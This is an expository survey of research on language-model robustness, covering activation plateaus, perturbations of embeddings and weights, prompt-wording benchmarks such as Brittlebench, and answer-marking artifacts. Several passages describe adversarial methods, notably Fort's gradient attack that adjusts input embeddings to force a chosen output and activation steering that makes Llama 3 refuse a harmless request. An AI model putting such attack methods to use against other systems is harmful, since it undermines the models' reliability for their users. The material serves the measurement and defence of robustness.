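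The test was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models produced similar curves, but Gemma did not. Replacing the vector after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B, instead of after the first, made the curve smoother, but it still had a clear jump.

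### Which directions break a plateau

An activation can move in many directions besides the line between two prompts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared several kinds of direction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026). They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 five-token web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this change exceeds a threshold.

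Some of their directions represented concepts, such as gender and wealth. To get the gender direction, they averaged the differences between the activations for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For the gender and wealth directions, the response was larger than for random directions at every angle, in at least 63% of the texts. Rotating the activations along concept directions also changed the content of the output. After a 30° rotation towards poverty, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with "was so poor that he had no money to buy food".

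Their main test combined two directions. Let x₁ be the movement along one direction divided by the movement that breaks the plateau in that direction alone, and define x₂ in the same way for the other. They found that the edge of the plateau closely follows

x₁^p + x₂^p = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the scaled movement matters, and an even mixture leaves the plateau at the same scaled distance as either pure direction. A quadratic measure such as the Fisher matrix would also give p = 2 if the two directions don't interact. If p is above 2, the mixture has to move further before it leaves the plateau, so the pure directions are special.

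| Kind of direction | Average p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Concept (difference between matched sentences) | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Features found by a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Optimised for the largest later change | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Main axes of variation in the activations | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

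A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to split activations into recognisable parts. The result for concept directions held across five other models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, and across other layers, thresholds and measures of change, with averages between 2.24 and 2.63.

The difference is consistent but small. An even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as a pure direction, which is only 5% further at p = 2.3, the median for concept directions. If each direction had its own independent threshold, the figure would be 41%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect the true p to be higher, since their concept directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a toy network whose features they knew, p was 3 to 3.4. It fell to 2.3–2.6 when they tilted the directions away from the true ones by about as much as they suspect their concept directions are off.

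Their explanation is that a network storing more concepts than it has dimensions must suppress interference between them while letting real signals through. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that the layers push any slightly unusual activation back towards the region of ordinary activations.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (October 2026) found evidence of such a pull in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. (These basins are regions of activations, unrelated to the basins around trained weights.) They moved activations of Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models around circles and measured how fast the output of later layers changed. They found a barrier, where the output changed quickly, between two activations from real text, but none between two synthetic activations with the same average and covariance as real ones. The chance that a randomly chosen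 real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair (the AUROC) was 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Crossing a barrier between regions of activation space can change the whole answer. When Finlayson and colleagues moved the activation at a single token position into the region associated with refusals, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused a harmless request.

### Random noise and optimised changes

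The simplest test of this kind adds Gaussian noise to every token's embedding. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on models with 27.5 million parameters, one trained normally and another with a penalty that discourages arrangements of the embeddings in which attention becomes numerically unstable. The penalty barely affected perplexity on clean encyclopedia text (15.57 against 15.53).

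| Perturbation | Text | Perplexity multiplied by, normal training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise, σ = 0.25 | Encyclopedia | 776 | 365 |
| Independent noise, σ = 0.25 | Simple books | 413 | 131 |
| Shared direction, σ = 6 | Encyclopedia | 419 | 273 |
| Shared direction, σ = 6 | Simple books | 251 | 108 |

The shared-direction test moved all embeddings along one random line by different amounts. Because each embedding has 384 numbers, both tests moved each vector by an average of about 4.8 or 4.9, despite their very different values of σ. Independent noise was therefore more damaging at nearly the same average length.

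These are the largest perturbations Agarwal and colleagues tried, and they are not small. The normally trained model's perplexity rose by a factor of 776, from 15.7 to about 12,000. Giving all 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would result in a perplexity of 8,192, so the model did worse than that. Agarwal and colleagues compared pairs of models trained from the same random seed, so the spread they show comes from different samples of text and doesn't include variation between training runs.

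Noise picks its direction blindly. An older experiment shows how much a deliberate choice can do. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, took a random context and a random target sequence, then used 300 steps of gradient-based optimisation to adjust the embeddings of the first a tokens until the model produced the target exactly. The longest target that succeeded half the time grew in proportion to a:

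t_max = κa

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one token's embedding can dictate.

| Model | Numbers per embedding | Tokens dictated (κ) | Numbers needed per dictated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
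| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 28 |

The linear relation held well within one model. It also held when Fort let the optimiser change only a fraction of the numbers in each embedding, or required one change to work on several contexts at once. The relation is looser across models, where the last column varies more than threefold. Pythia-2.8B has more numbers per embedding than Pythia-1.4B but a lower κ.

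Fort's explanation for the vulnerability is that an attacker who controls many more input dimensions than the output has can usually find a change that produces any output they want. The experiment doesn't measure how small such a change can be, because the optimiser could move the embeddings any distance. It therefore doesn't contradict the plateaus, which concern short moves.

Replacing tokens gave far less control than changing their embeddings. In Pythia-70M, Fort had to replace 8 to 12 input tokens to dictate each output token. But a token carries only about 16 bits, whereas an embedding of 512 16-bit numbers has 8,192. The token attack used 8 to 12 bits of input per bit of output and the embedding attack used about 22, so the embedding attack was stronger only because it had many more bits to change.

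*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) took the idea further by training one input vector to make a model reproduce a whole text. The longest text had 1,568 tokens, compared with a theoretical limit of about 1,931 for a vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256. In its experiments, capacity depended on the text's cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly the model predicts it unaided. This may partly explain why Fort's limits were so much lower, since random tokens are as hard to predict as text can be.

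### Sensitivity and wrong answers

If wrong answers rested on fragile internal states, developers could detect them by adding noise and measuring how much those states move. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) tested this on yes-or-no factual questions. It added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the input embeddings, 40 times per question, and divided the movement of the final layer's hidden state by the movement of the input. It then compared this ratio for confident wrong answers and confident correct answers.

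| Model | Extra sensitivity of confident wrong answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +2.2% | −2.8% to +7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +6.1% | −1.0% to +13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +0.4% | −5.9% to +6.9% |

Okutomi treated any difference within 10% as negligible. By that standard, the Llama and Qwen models showed no meaningful gap, and the DeepSeek result is inconclusive. The test has two weaknesses. It measures how far the hidden state moved, which may not reflect how close the answer was to changing. The confidence ratings also came from another model, GPT-4.1 mini. If those ratings also defined the two groups, the test compared questions GPT-4.1 mini got right with ones it got wrong, and the open models may have missed different questions.

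Llama-3.1-8B also gave wrong answers with a large margin on a mathematics problem studied by Liu and colleagues. With worked examples in the prompt, it solved the problem every time, with a margin of 3.25. When the researchers removed the examples, clarified the question and added an instruction to use algebra, accuracy fell to zero and the margin rose to 11.29.

*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, which moves the final hidden state for each answer token in steps along the gradient of that token's loss and recalculates the logits. A classifier trained on labelled answers then uses the results to estimate whether the answer is correct. The classifier also receives features of the unperturbed state, so good performance wouldn't by itself show that stability indicates correctness. The perturbed logits depend only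 on the final hidden state h and the output weights W, so the perturbations don't test the earlier layers.

A related task is to predict which rewordings will turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, 193 of 2,394 reworded questions had this effect on Qwen3-32B. The margin on the original question predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.869. A gradient calculation halfway through the network, which estimated how much the rewording would reduce the margin, reached only 0.683. The best predictor combined the original margin with how far the hidden state had moved by a late layer and how much that movement grew over the next few layers. Its AUROC was 0.953 for Qwen3-32B and 0.910 for Gemma 4 31B. It is of limited use as a warning, because measuring the movement requires running the model on the reworded question, and by then the answer is available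 too.

Size alone did not explain the failures. In a further test on new questions, the researchers moved the output of one attention component in Qwen3-32B towards its value for the original wording. This corrected 13 of 27 failures, while matched changes in random directions corrected none in 108 attempts.

### SALMAN's score for individual prompts

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SALMAN*, rank prompts by fragility without perturbing them. They reduce each prompt in a dataset to one vector from the model's first layer and one from its last, and link similar prompts into a network at each layer. The distance between two prompts is their effective resistance, the electrical resistance between them if every link were a resistor. For a prompt p and a neighbour q, let γ be their distance at the last layer divided by their distance at the first. The score is the average over neighbours of

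γ³ + γ⁻³

A high score indicates fragility. A neighbour contributes 2 to the score if γ is 1, and 8.1 if the model either doubles or halves the distance. Doubling raises the score because similar prompts then lead to different outputs. Cheng and colleagues also count halving as poor robustness, although a model that maps different prompts to similar outputs should be less likely to change its answer after a small edit. A γ of 1 is meaningful only if the distances at both layers are on the same scale.

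The ranking was tested by editing the 1% of prompts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest, using equal numbers of character changes, and measuring the cosine similarity between the output vectors before and after, where 1 means no change in direction. On film reviews, GPT-2's similarity was 0.999 for the prompts ranked robust and 0.915 for those ranked fragile. For LLaMA-7B-v2 the figures were 0.987 and 0.916, but the gap was smaller on a test of logical inference, at 0.993 and 0.984.

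They also compared the ranking with two simpler ones, using synonym replacements on GPT-2:

| Ranking | Film reviews, robust / fragile | Inference, robust / fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the embeddings | 0.9953 / 0.9986 | 0.9918 / 0.9898 |
| Jacobian | 0.9964 / 0.9965 | 0.9942 / 0.9793 |
| SALMAN | 0.9981 / 0.9772 | 0.9995 / 0.9730 |

SALMAN separated the groups best on both datasets, and on film reviews the other two rankings put the groups in the wrong order. The output probabilities gave a similar result. On film reviews, edits produced a KL divergence of 0.19 for GPT-2's fragile prompts and less than 0.000001 for its robust ones. All these comparisons use only the two extremes of the ranking, so they don't show how well it orders the 98% of prompts in between. They also measure how far the output moved, without counting how many answers changed.

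## Changing the wording of the prompt

Most people who use a chatbot change the wording of their prompts without noticing, by mistyping a word or asking the same thing in another way. To measure the effect in a wording test, the tester writes several variants of each question, checks that they mean the same thing, runs the model on all of them and compares the answers.

### One question in six wordings

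In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) gave Llama2-Chat 13B a passage on calculus and asked "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" The correct answer is no, but the model answered yes. It also answered yes to two paraphrases and to a version that began with a capital letter. It answered no when the whole question was in capitals, and when the question began with a capital but had no question mark.

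Before running such a test, researchers need to check that the variants mean the same thing. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) combines several checks. Three language models rated the similarity of its prompts at 79–84% on average, the average similarity of the embeddings was 0.93, and human annotators judged whether each pair of prompts asked for the same task. Embedding similarity is the weakest check, because sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) is stricter about what counts as a variant. It accepts typos, line breaks and synonyms, but treats a fully rewritten prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test.

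The next step is to score the change. Many studies used the performance drop rate, which is the fraction of the original score that the model loses on the variants. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a rate of 87.5%, but the opposite rise gives −700%. In the calculus example the rate is undefined, because the original score was zero. Averages over a dataset leave such questions out, so they miss some of the improvements. Ackerman and colleagues proposed Cohen's h instead, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

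h = 2 arcsin √(score on variants) − 2 arcsin √(original score)

Dividing it by π gives a score that ranges from −1 to 1. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 then scores −0.5, the opposite rise scores 0.5, and the calculus question, with two of five variants correct, scores 0.44.

Ackerman and colleagues averaged both h and its absolute value over each dataset. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, Llama3-Instruct 70B's accuracy fell from 37% to 33%. The average h was −0.04, but the average absolute value was 0.15, so most of the gains and losses cancelled out, as they do in compressed models.

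Many reports give both the mean score and the worst one. The worst score can mean the score under the single worst wording, or the score when the worst wording is chosen separately for each question. Suppose a test has three questions and three wordings, and each wording makes the model fail a different question. The model scores 67% under every wording, so its worst score is 67% by the first definition. The second definition gives zero, because the model fails each question under one of the wordings.

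### Brittlebench

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on altered versions of six multiple-choice tests. They used four groups of changes:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words such as "the" and "of", extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text.
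- Added context: a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases written by GPT-4o: different words, different sentence structure, or a free rewrite.

A change counted as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level changes and found five that failed this test, including one where a split had broken up "greater than". On a smaller sample, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 94% of the time. However, the changes were not always small, since the default setting gave each word a 50% chance of a typo.

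The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most damaging change in each group, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
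| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Claude lost an average of 3.2 points across the six word-level changes, about half of what it lost from the worst one. Larger models were not much more robust to these changes, since the worst of them lowered every model's score by 6.5 to 9.4 points. The effect of padding varied much more between models. Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores, and both Llama 3.1 models scored higher on all three kinds of paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. If so, paraphrases written by a model understate the effect of rewording by people.

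Combined changes usually lowered accuracy more than single changes. On MMLU, some pairs of changes lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 45 points, and the order of the changes affected the result.

The changes also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any swap, even one between two models with nearly equal scores. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six lowers the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.94. When the prompts contained no worked examples, changes to the spaces around punctuation disturbed the ranking only slightly, with an average correlation of 0.91, but the average was 0.63 for changes to the line breaks before and after the text.

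The largest losses came on a programming test, HumanEval, where word-level changes cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model copied the broken spacing into its programs, which then failed to run. The check that the changes preserved meaning did not cover this test, and splitting a word is a more serious change in code than in prose.

### Wording or difficulty

A model's grades vary both because some questions are harder than others and because the same question gets different grades in different wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate these two sources. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a be the share of wordings in which the model answers a given question correctly. Then

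Var(Y) = Var(a) + E[a(1 − a)]

where the variance and the average on the right are taken over questions. Var(a) comes from difficulty and E[a(1 − a)] from wording. The brittleness score is the wording term divided by the total. Two invented models show how it behaves:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 60% | 95% |
| Questions right in half the wordings | 20% | 5% |
| Questions always wrong | 20% | 0% |
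| Variance from difficulty | 0.160 | 0.012 |
| Variance from wording | 0.050 | 0.0125 |
| Brittleness score | 24% | 51% |

Changing the wording affects a quarter as many questions in model 2 as in model 1, but model 2's score is twice as high because its questions differ so little in difficulty.

The brittleness score was around 50% for most of the open models and above 25% for the two commercial ones. With all models combined, wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA but less than half on the other four tests. Romanou and colleagues think the models have nearly mastered MMLU and GPQA, so wording is the main remaining source of variation, as in model 2. Random guessing would also produce a high brittleness score, because the grade on every question would vary between wordings. Guessing may better explain the result on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science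 questions.

Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so the wording term also includes any differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, such as those from rounding. They therefore treat the term as an upper limit. The score also depends on which changes they chose, since harsher ones would raise it for every model.

One remedy tested at inference time was asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step. Without reasoning, three damaging word-level changes reduced its accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21%. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 93.02% to 90.64%. The loss shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points, but the relative increase in errors was almost the same, at 35% without reasoning and 34% with it.

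The changes also lowered GPT-5's scores for the quality of the reasoning by about 2 points out of 100. Correct answers tended to have better reasoning, which Romanou and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning helps only when the change leaves it intact. But GPT-5 had the correct answer when it graded the reasoning, which may have influenced its scores.

Claude's 92% accuracy here is far above its 78.6% in the main results, where the same three changes lowered its accuracy by 5.1 points on average. The reasoning analysis left out questions where the software could not find an answer in the model's text. The two analyses may also weight the six tests differently, but the gap suggests that some of the losses in the main results came from answers the software couldn't read.

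### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

The evidence of this problem is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 10.7% on the multiple-choice tests when its prompts contained worked examples and quotation-mark padding. Guessing would score roughly 20–25%, so many of its answers were probably missing or unreadable.

Other studies have found the same kind of failure. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined a security test whose prompt showed the required format with a placeholder for the answer. Four of ten models failed to answer properly, for instance by copying the placeholder, and all four gave valid responses once the researchers removed it. In another case, the software took the first option letter in a model's explanation as its answer, which created a 48-point gap between that model and similar ones. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026)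 describes models that wrote the word "ANSWER" in the box meant for their result. On one set of mathematics problems, all the gains from an earlier method for changing how a model uses its layers came from fixing this and one other formatting failure.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such marking problems explain much of the prompt sensitivity in the literature. They tested seven models with 12 templates that varied the instructions and answer format. For multiple-choice tests they first used likelihood scoring, which picks the option with the highest probability and ignores what the model would actually write. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a school science test, then ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was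 only 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

Model rankings also became more consistent. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the marking software recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with either method, so good rules can work as well as a judge.

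Individual answers can change between right and wrong even when average accuracy is stable. Human annotators graded Gemma-2-9B's answers to 50 of the ARC questions under all 12 templates. For 14% of the questions, the grade depended on the template, even though average accuracy hardly changed. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a harder science test, and 27% over all six tests. Hua and colleagues describe this variation as minimal. That is reasonable for comparing models by their average scores, but someone who asks a single question could get a right or a wrong answer depending on the template.

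Language models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 study, asked two models to compare responses under two versions of the judging instructions. The majority verdict was the same under both versions for eight of ten questions with GPT-4o-mini and seven of ten with GPT-4.1-mini. This sample is tiny, and choosing the better of two responses is harder than checking an answer against a key. Hua and colleagues' results barely changed when they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

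Likelihood scoring can also favour particular phrasings of the answer options. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests a method that scores each option by its most probable paraphrase. On ARC-Challenge, four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters had gaps of 3.0 to 7.3 points between English and Spanish under standard scoring, and the new method narrowed them.

In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by up to 30 points. The separator can affect both what the model answers and how it formats the answer, so the accuracy shift alone doesn't show how much each contributed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that studies publish at least the exact template, the decoding settings, the order of the questions, the number of prompt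 variants and the rule for combining their scores. To distinguish the two effects, a reader would also need the share of answers that the software failed to extract.

### Typos and tokens

Comparing the model's probabilities directly avoids the marking problem. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) did this in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* for 18 models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They deleted random words or replaced random characters in 1,000 sentences, at rates of up to 50%. At each rate, they measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after the change. JS divergence is a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

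They then plotted 1 − JS against the noise rate for each model. With missing words, the 18 curves nearly coincided. The standard deviation between models was 2.0% of the mean, compared with 4.8% for replaced characters. For keyboard typos, scanning errors and swapped letters, which were tested on a smaller group of models, it was 4.6–5.5%.

Tao and colleagues trace the difference to tokenization. Deleting a word removes its tokens and mostly leaves the others unchanged, whereas a typo makes the tokenizer split the word differently. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. Tokenizers with different vocabularies also split the same misspelling differently, which makes the models' curves diverge.

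The best evidence for this explanation comes from a different kind of model, which turns a sentence into a single vector. Across nine such models, the spread under character noise was 14.2%, but within two groups that shared a tokenizer it was 5.6% and 8.6%. Tao and colleagues also trained a model that reads one character at a time, so that a typo can't change how the rest of the word is split. With 10% of characters replaced, it kept 70% of its original score, while three models with ordinary tokenizers kept 49–55%. However, word edits moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as character edits that changed the same number of tokens, so the number of changed tokens is not the whole explanation.

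For language models, the contrast between the two kinds of noise depends partly on the scale. Because 1 − JS never falls below 0.31, differences between models look small relative to the mean. When Tao and colleagues instead divided JS by the level at which it stops rising, the spread between models was still larger for replaced characters (7.0%) than for missing words (5.7%), but only slightly.

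A shared average curve is also a poor guide to individual sentences. The choice of model accounted for 0.7% of the variation in how far the probabilities moved under word noise and 4.6% under character noise. Most of the rest came from the sentences themselves and from which words or characters the noise happened to change.

### Comparing sampled answers

For chatbots that show only text, the test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, called distribution-based perturbation analysis, works as follows:

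1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. Convert each answer to an embedding.
3. Calculate the similarity of every pair of original answers. These values, P₀, describe the model's own variation.
4. Calculate the similarity of every original answer to every answer from the changed prompt. Call these values P₁.
5. Take the JS divergence between P₀ and P₁ as the effect size.
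6. Shuffle all 2k answers into two random groups, recalculate the effect size, and repeat this B times.

The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an effect at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B), where B is the total number of shuffles. If 9 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the observed effect, p is 10/1,000 = 0.01. Shuffling reuses the same answers, so it requires no further calls to the model.

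One experiment put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a medical question. With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles changed the answers significantly, but "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" did. The medical roles still had effect sizes between 0.20 and 0.25 because two finite samples always differ somewhat by chance, so an effect size of 0.2 is hard to interpret without its p-value.

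The method can also miss a large change. Suppose a model answers the original prompt "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and always answers the changed prompt "yes". About half of the original pairs match, and so do about half of the pairs that combine an original answer with a new one. P₀ and P₁ are nearly identical, so the effect size is close to zero, although the total variation distance between the two answer distributions is 0.5. Running the test in the other direction would detect this change, because all pairs of answers to the changed prompt match but only about half of the mixed pairs do.

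The result also depends on the embedding model. The table gives effect sizes for the same roles with four embedding models, and an asterisk marks results with p below 0.05.

| Role | Ada | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.03* | 0.03* | 0.02* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
| Child | 0.33* | 0.48* | 0.41* | 0.35* |

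The role "child" had the largest effect with all four embedding models. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with Ada, but all of them did with each of the other three models. The distance measure can also affect which roles are significant. When the researchers replaced JS divergence with energy distance, all eight roles became significant. A significant result therefore means that the answers differ in some way that the chosen embedding and distance pick up, which might be tone rather than medical advice.

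### Correcting a systematic shift

Random typos might be expected to push a model's logits up as often as down. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, argue that they often shift the average too, and that developers can correct for this. For any quantity M inside the model, such as a logit, they define the shift as

E[M(x + δ)] − M(x)

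where x is the original input and δ is random noise. The shift can differ from zero even if the noise itself averages zero, because the model is nonlinear. Take a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. At an input of 0 it outputs 0. If noise moves the input to 1 or −1 equally often, the output averages 0.5.

Zhou and colleagues use pairs of clean and noisy prompts to estimate the shift in each logit, then subtract the estimate. The correction is a linear function of the features that enter the final layer. Fitting it takes one regression and doesn't require the correct answers.

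They tested the method on classification tasks with two kinds of noise: changes to the prompt's format and changes to its text, such as typos and invisible characters. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies. The table gives averages over tasks, with losses as percentages of the original accuracy.

| Model and noise | Loss from noise | Share of loss recovered | Loss on clean prompts after correction |
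|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | 4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | 1.1% |

For Llama with text noise, the correction recovers about two-thirds of a 21% loss on noisy prompts, or roughly 14% of the original accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on clean prompts by 16%. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if noisy prompts are common. The tradeoff is much better for Qwen with format noise. Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which noise reduced performance by more than 1%, so the losses from noise are not typical of language tasks in general.

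The method can't help when noise scatters the logits widely without moving their average, and it isn't needed when the shift moves the logits away from the boundary between two answers. The simplest version, which applies one constant correction to all prompts, worked less often. In an example task with three models and two kinds of noise, the search found a suitable constant in only two of the six cases. The linear correction is more flexible and may repair errors that don't come from an average shift, so its success is only limited evidence that such shifts are the main cause of the losses.

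Zhou and colleagues also tried correcting hidden states on tasks with longer answers. Text noise reduced Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 34.3 points. A correction at layer 8 recovered 69% of that loss, but one at layer 32 made the loss about 80% larger.

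## Random noise in the weights

Rewording a prompt changes the input and leaves the model alone. Researchers can also keep every prompt fixed and disturb the model itself. In the simplest version, they draw a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each weight, multiply it by a scale σ, add it to the weight and rerun the benchmark:

θ′ = θ + σε, with ε ~ N(0, I)

To test robustness to random noise, researchers add independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight, then measure the model's score. Repeating this with larger values of σ gives a curve of score against σ. The Euclidean norm of the change in the weights is almost exactly σ√d, where d is the number of weights, so for a model with 7 billion weights, a σ of 0.001 gives a norm of about 84.

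The noise usually stays the same for the whole test. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), which simulates language models running on analog chips, each random seed produces one set of weight errors, used for every question. Repeating the test with a second seed shows how much the result depends on which weight errors were drawn.

### Three ways to scale the noise

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute noise, which adds σε to a weight w, from relative noise, which adds wσε. Absolute noise with σ = 0.01 typically moves a weight of 0.5 by about 2% and a weight of 0.01 by about 100%. Relative noise with σ = 0.02 moves both by about 2%.

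Relative noise also avoids the problem of units that affects the Jacobian norm, because rescaling a weight rescales its noise too.

A third option scales the noise to the spread of each weight's random initial value. Layers that started with small weights then get little noise, and the amount stays the same as training changes the weights.

Real hardware fits none of these exactly. *ASSERT* (2026) models noise measured on several analog chips with a variance of α|w| + b, so part of the variance is constant and part is proportional to the size of the weight. Making a weight four times as large therefore at most doubles the standard deviation of its noise.

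### Flat scores, then collapse

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added absolute noise to the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tested the models on four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. Each curve follows a single random direction, because different directions gave nearly identical results.

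Up to some σ the scores hardly changed, and beyond it they collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. Qwen2.5-7B's safety score stayed at 100% up to σ = 0.001, and its scores of 84% on mathematics and 76% on MMLU held up to 0.0015. Its programming score fell like this:

| σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 11% | 0% |

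The collapse is clear, but the flat region before it is short. The paper elsewhere gives this model's basin size as 0.003, and at that size the programming score had already fallen eight points.

The width of the basin depends on the model and the task. Llama and Qwen had safety basins about as wide as their MMLU basins, while Mistral's safety basin was much narrower. Easier tests such as MMLU tended to have wider basins than harder ones such as GPQA.

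Basins also grew with model size. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest (0.5 billion parameters) had no recognisable flat region, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's. Comparing models at the same absolute σ may understate this trend. Developers usually initialise wide layers with smaller weights so that sums over many inputs don't become too large. If the trained weights keep that pattern, the same σ is a larger relative disturbance in a larger model.

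### How many directions are safe

The space of possible weight changes has billions of dimensions, so testing random directions can only support a statistical claim about it. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled many directions, counted how many left Qwen2.5-7B's safety score at its best value, and calculated a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact confidence limit for a proportion. They report with 99% confidence that over 90% of directions preserve the best score at σ = 0.01, and over 65% do at σ = 0.02.

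With the stated sample of 100,000, the sampling error near 90% is about a quarter of a percentage point. If the measured share was close to the bound, roughly one direction in ten lowered the score. The result covers only random directions. A much shorter move in the steepest direction ruins the model.

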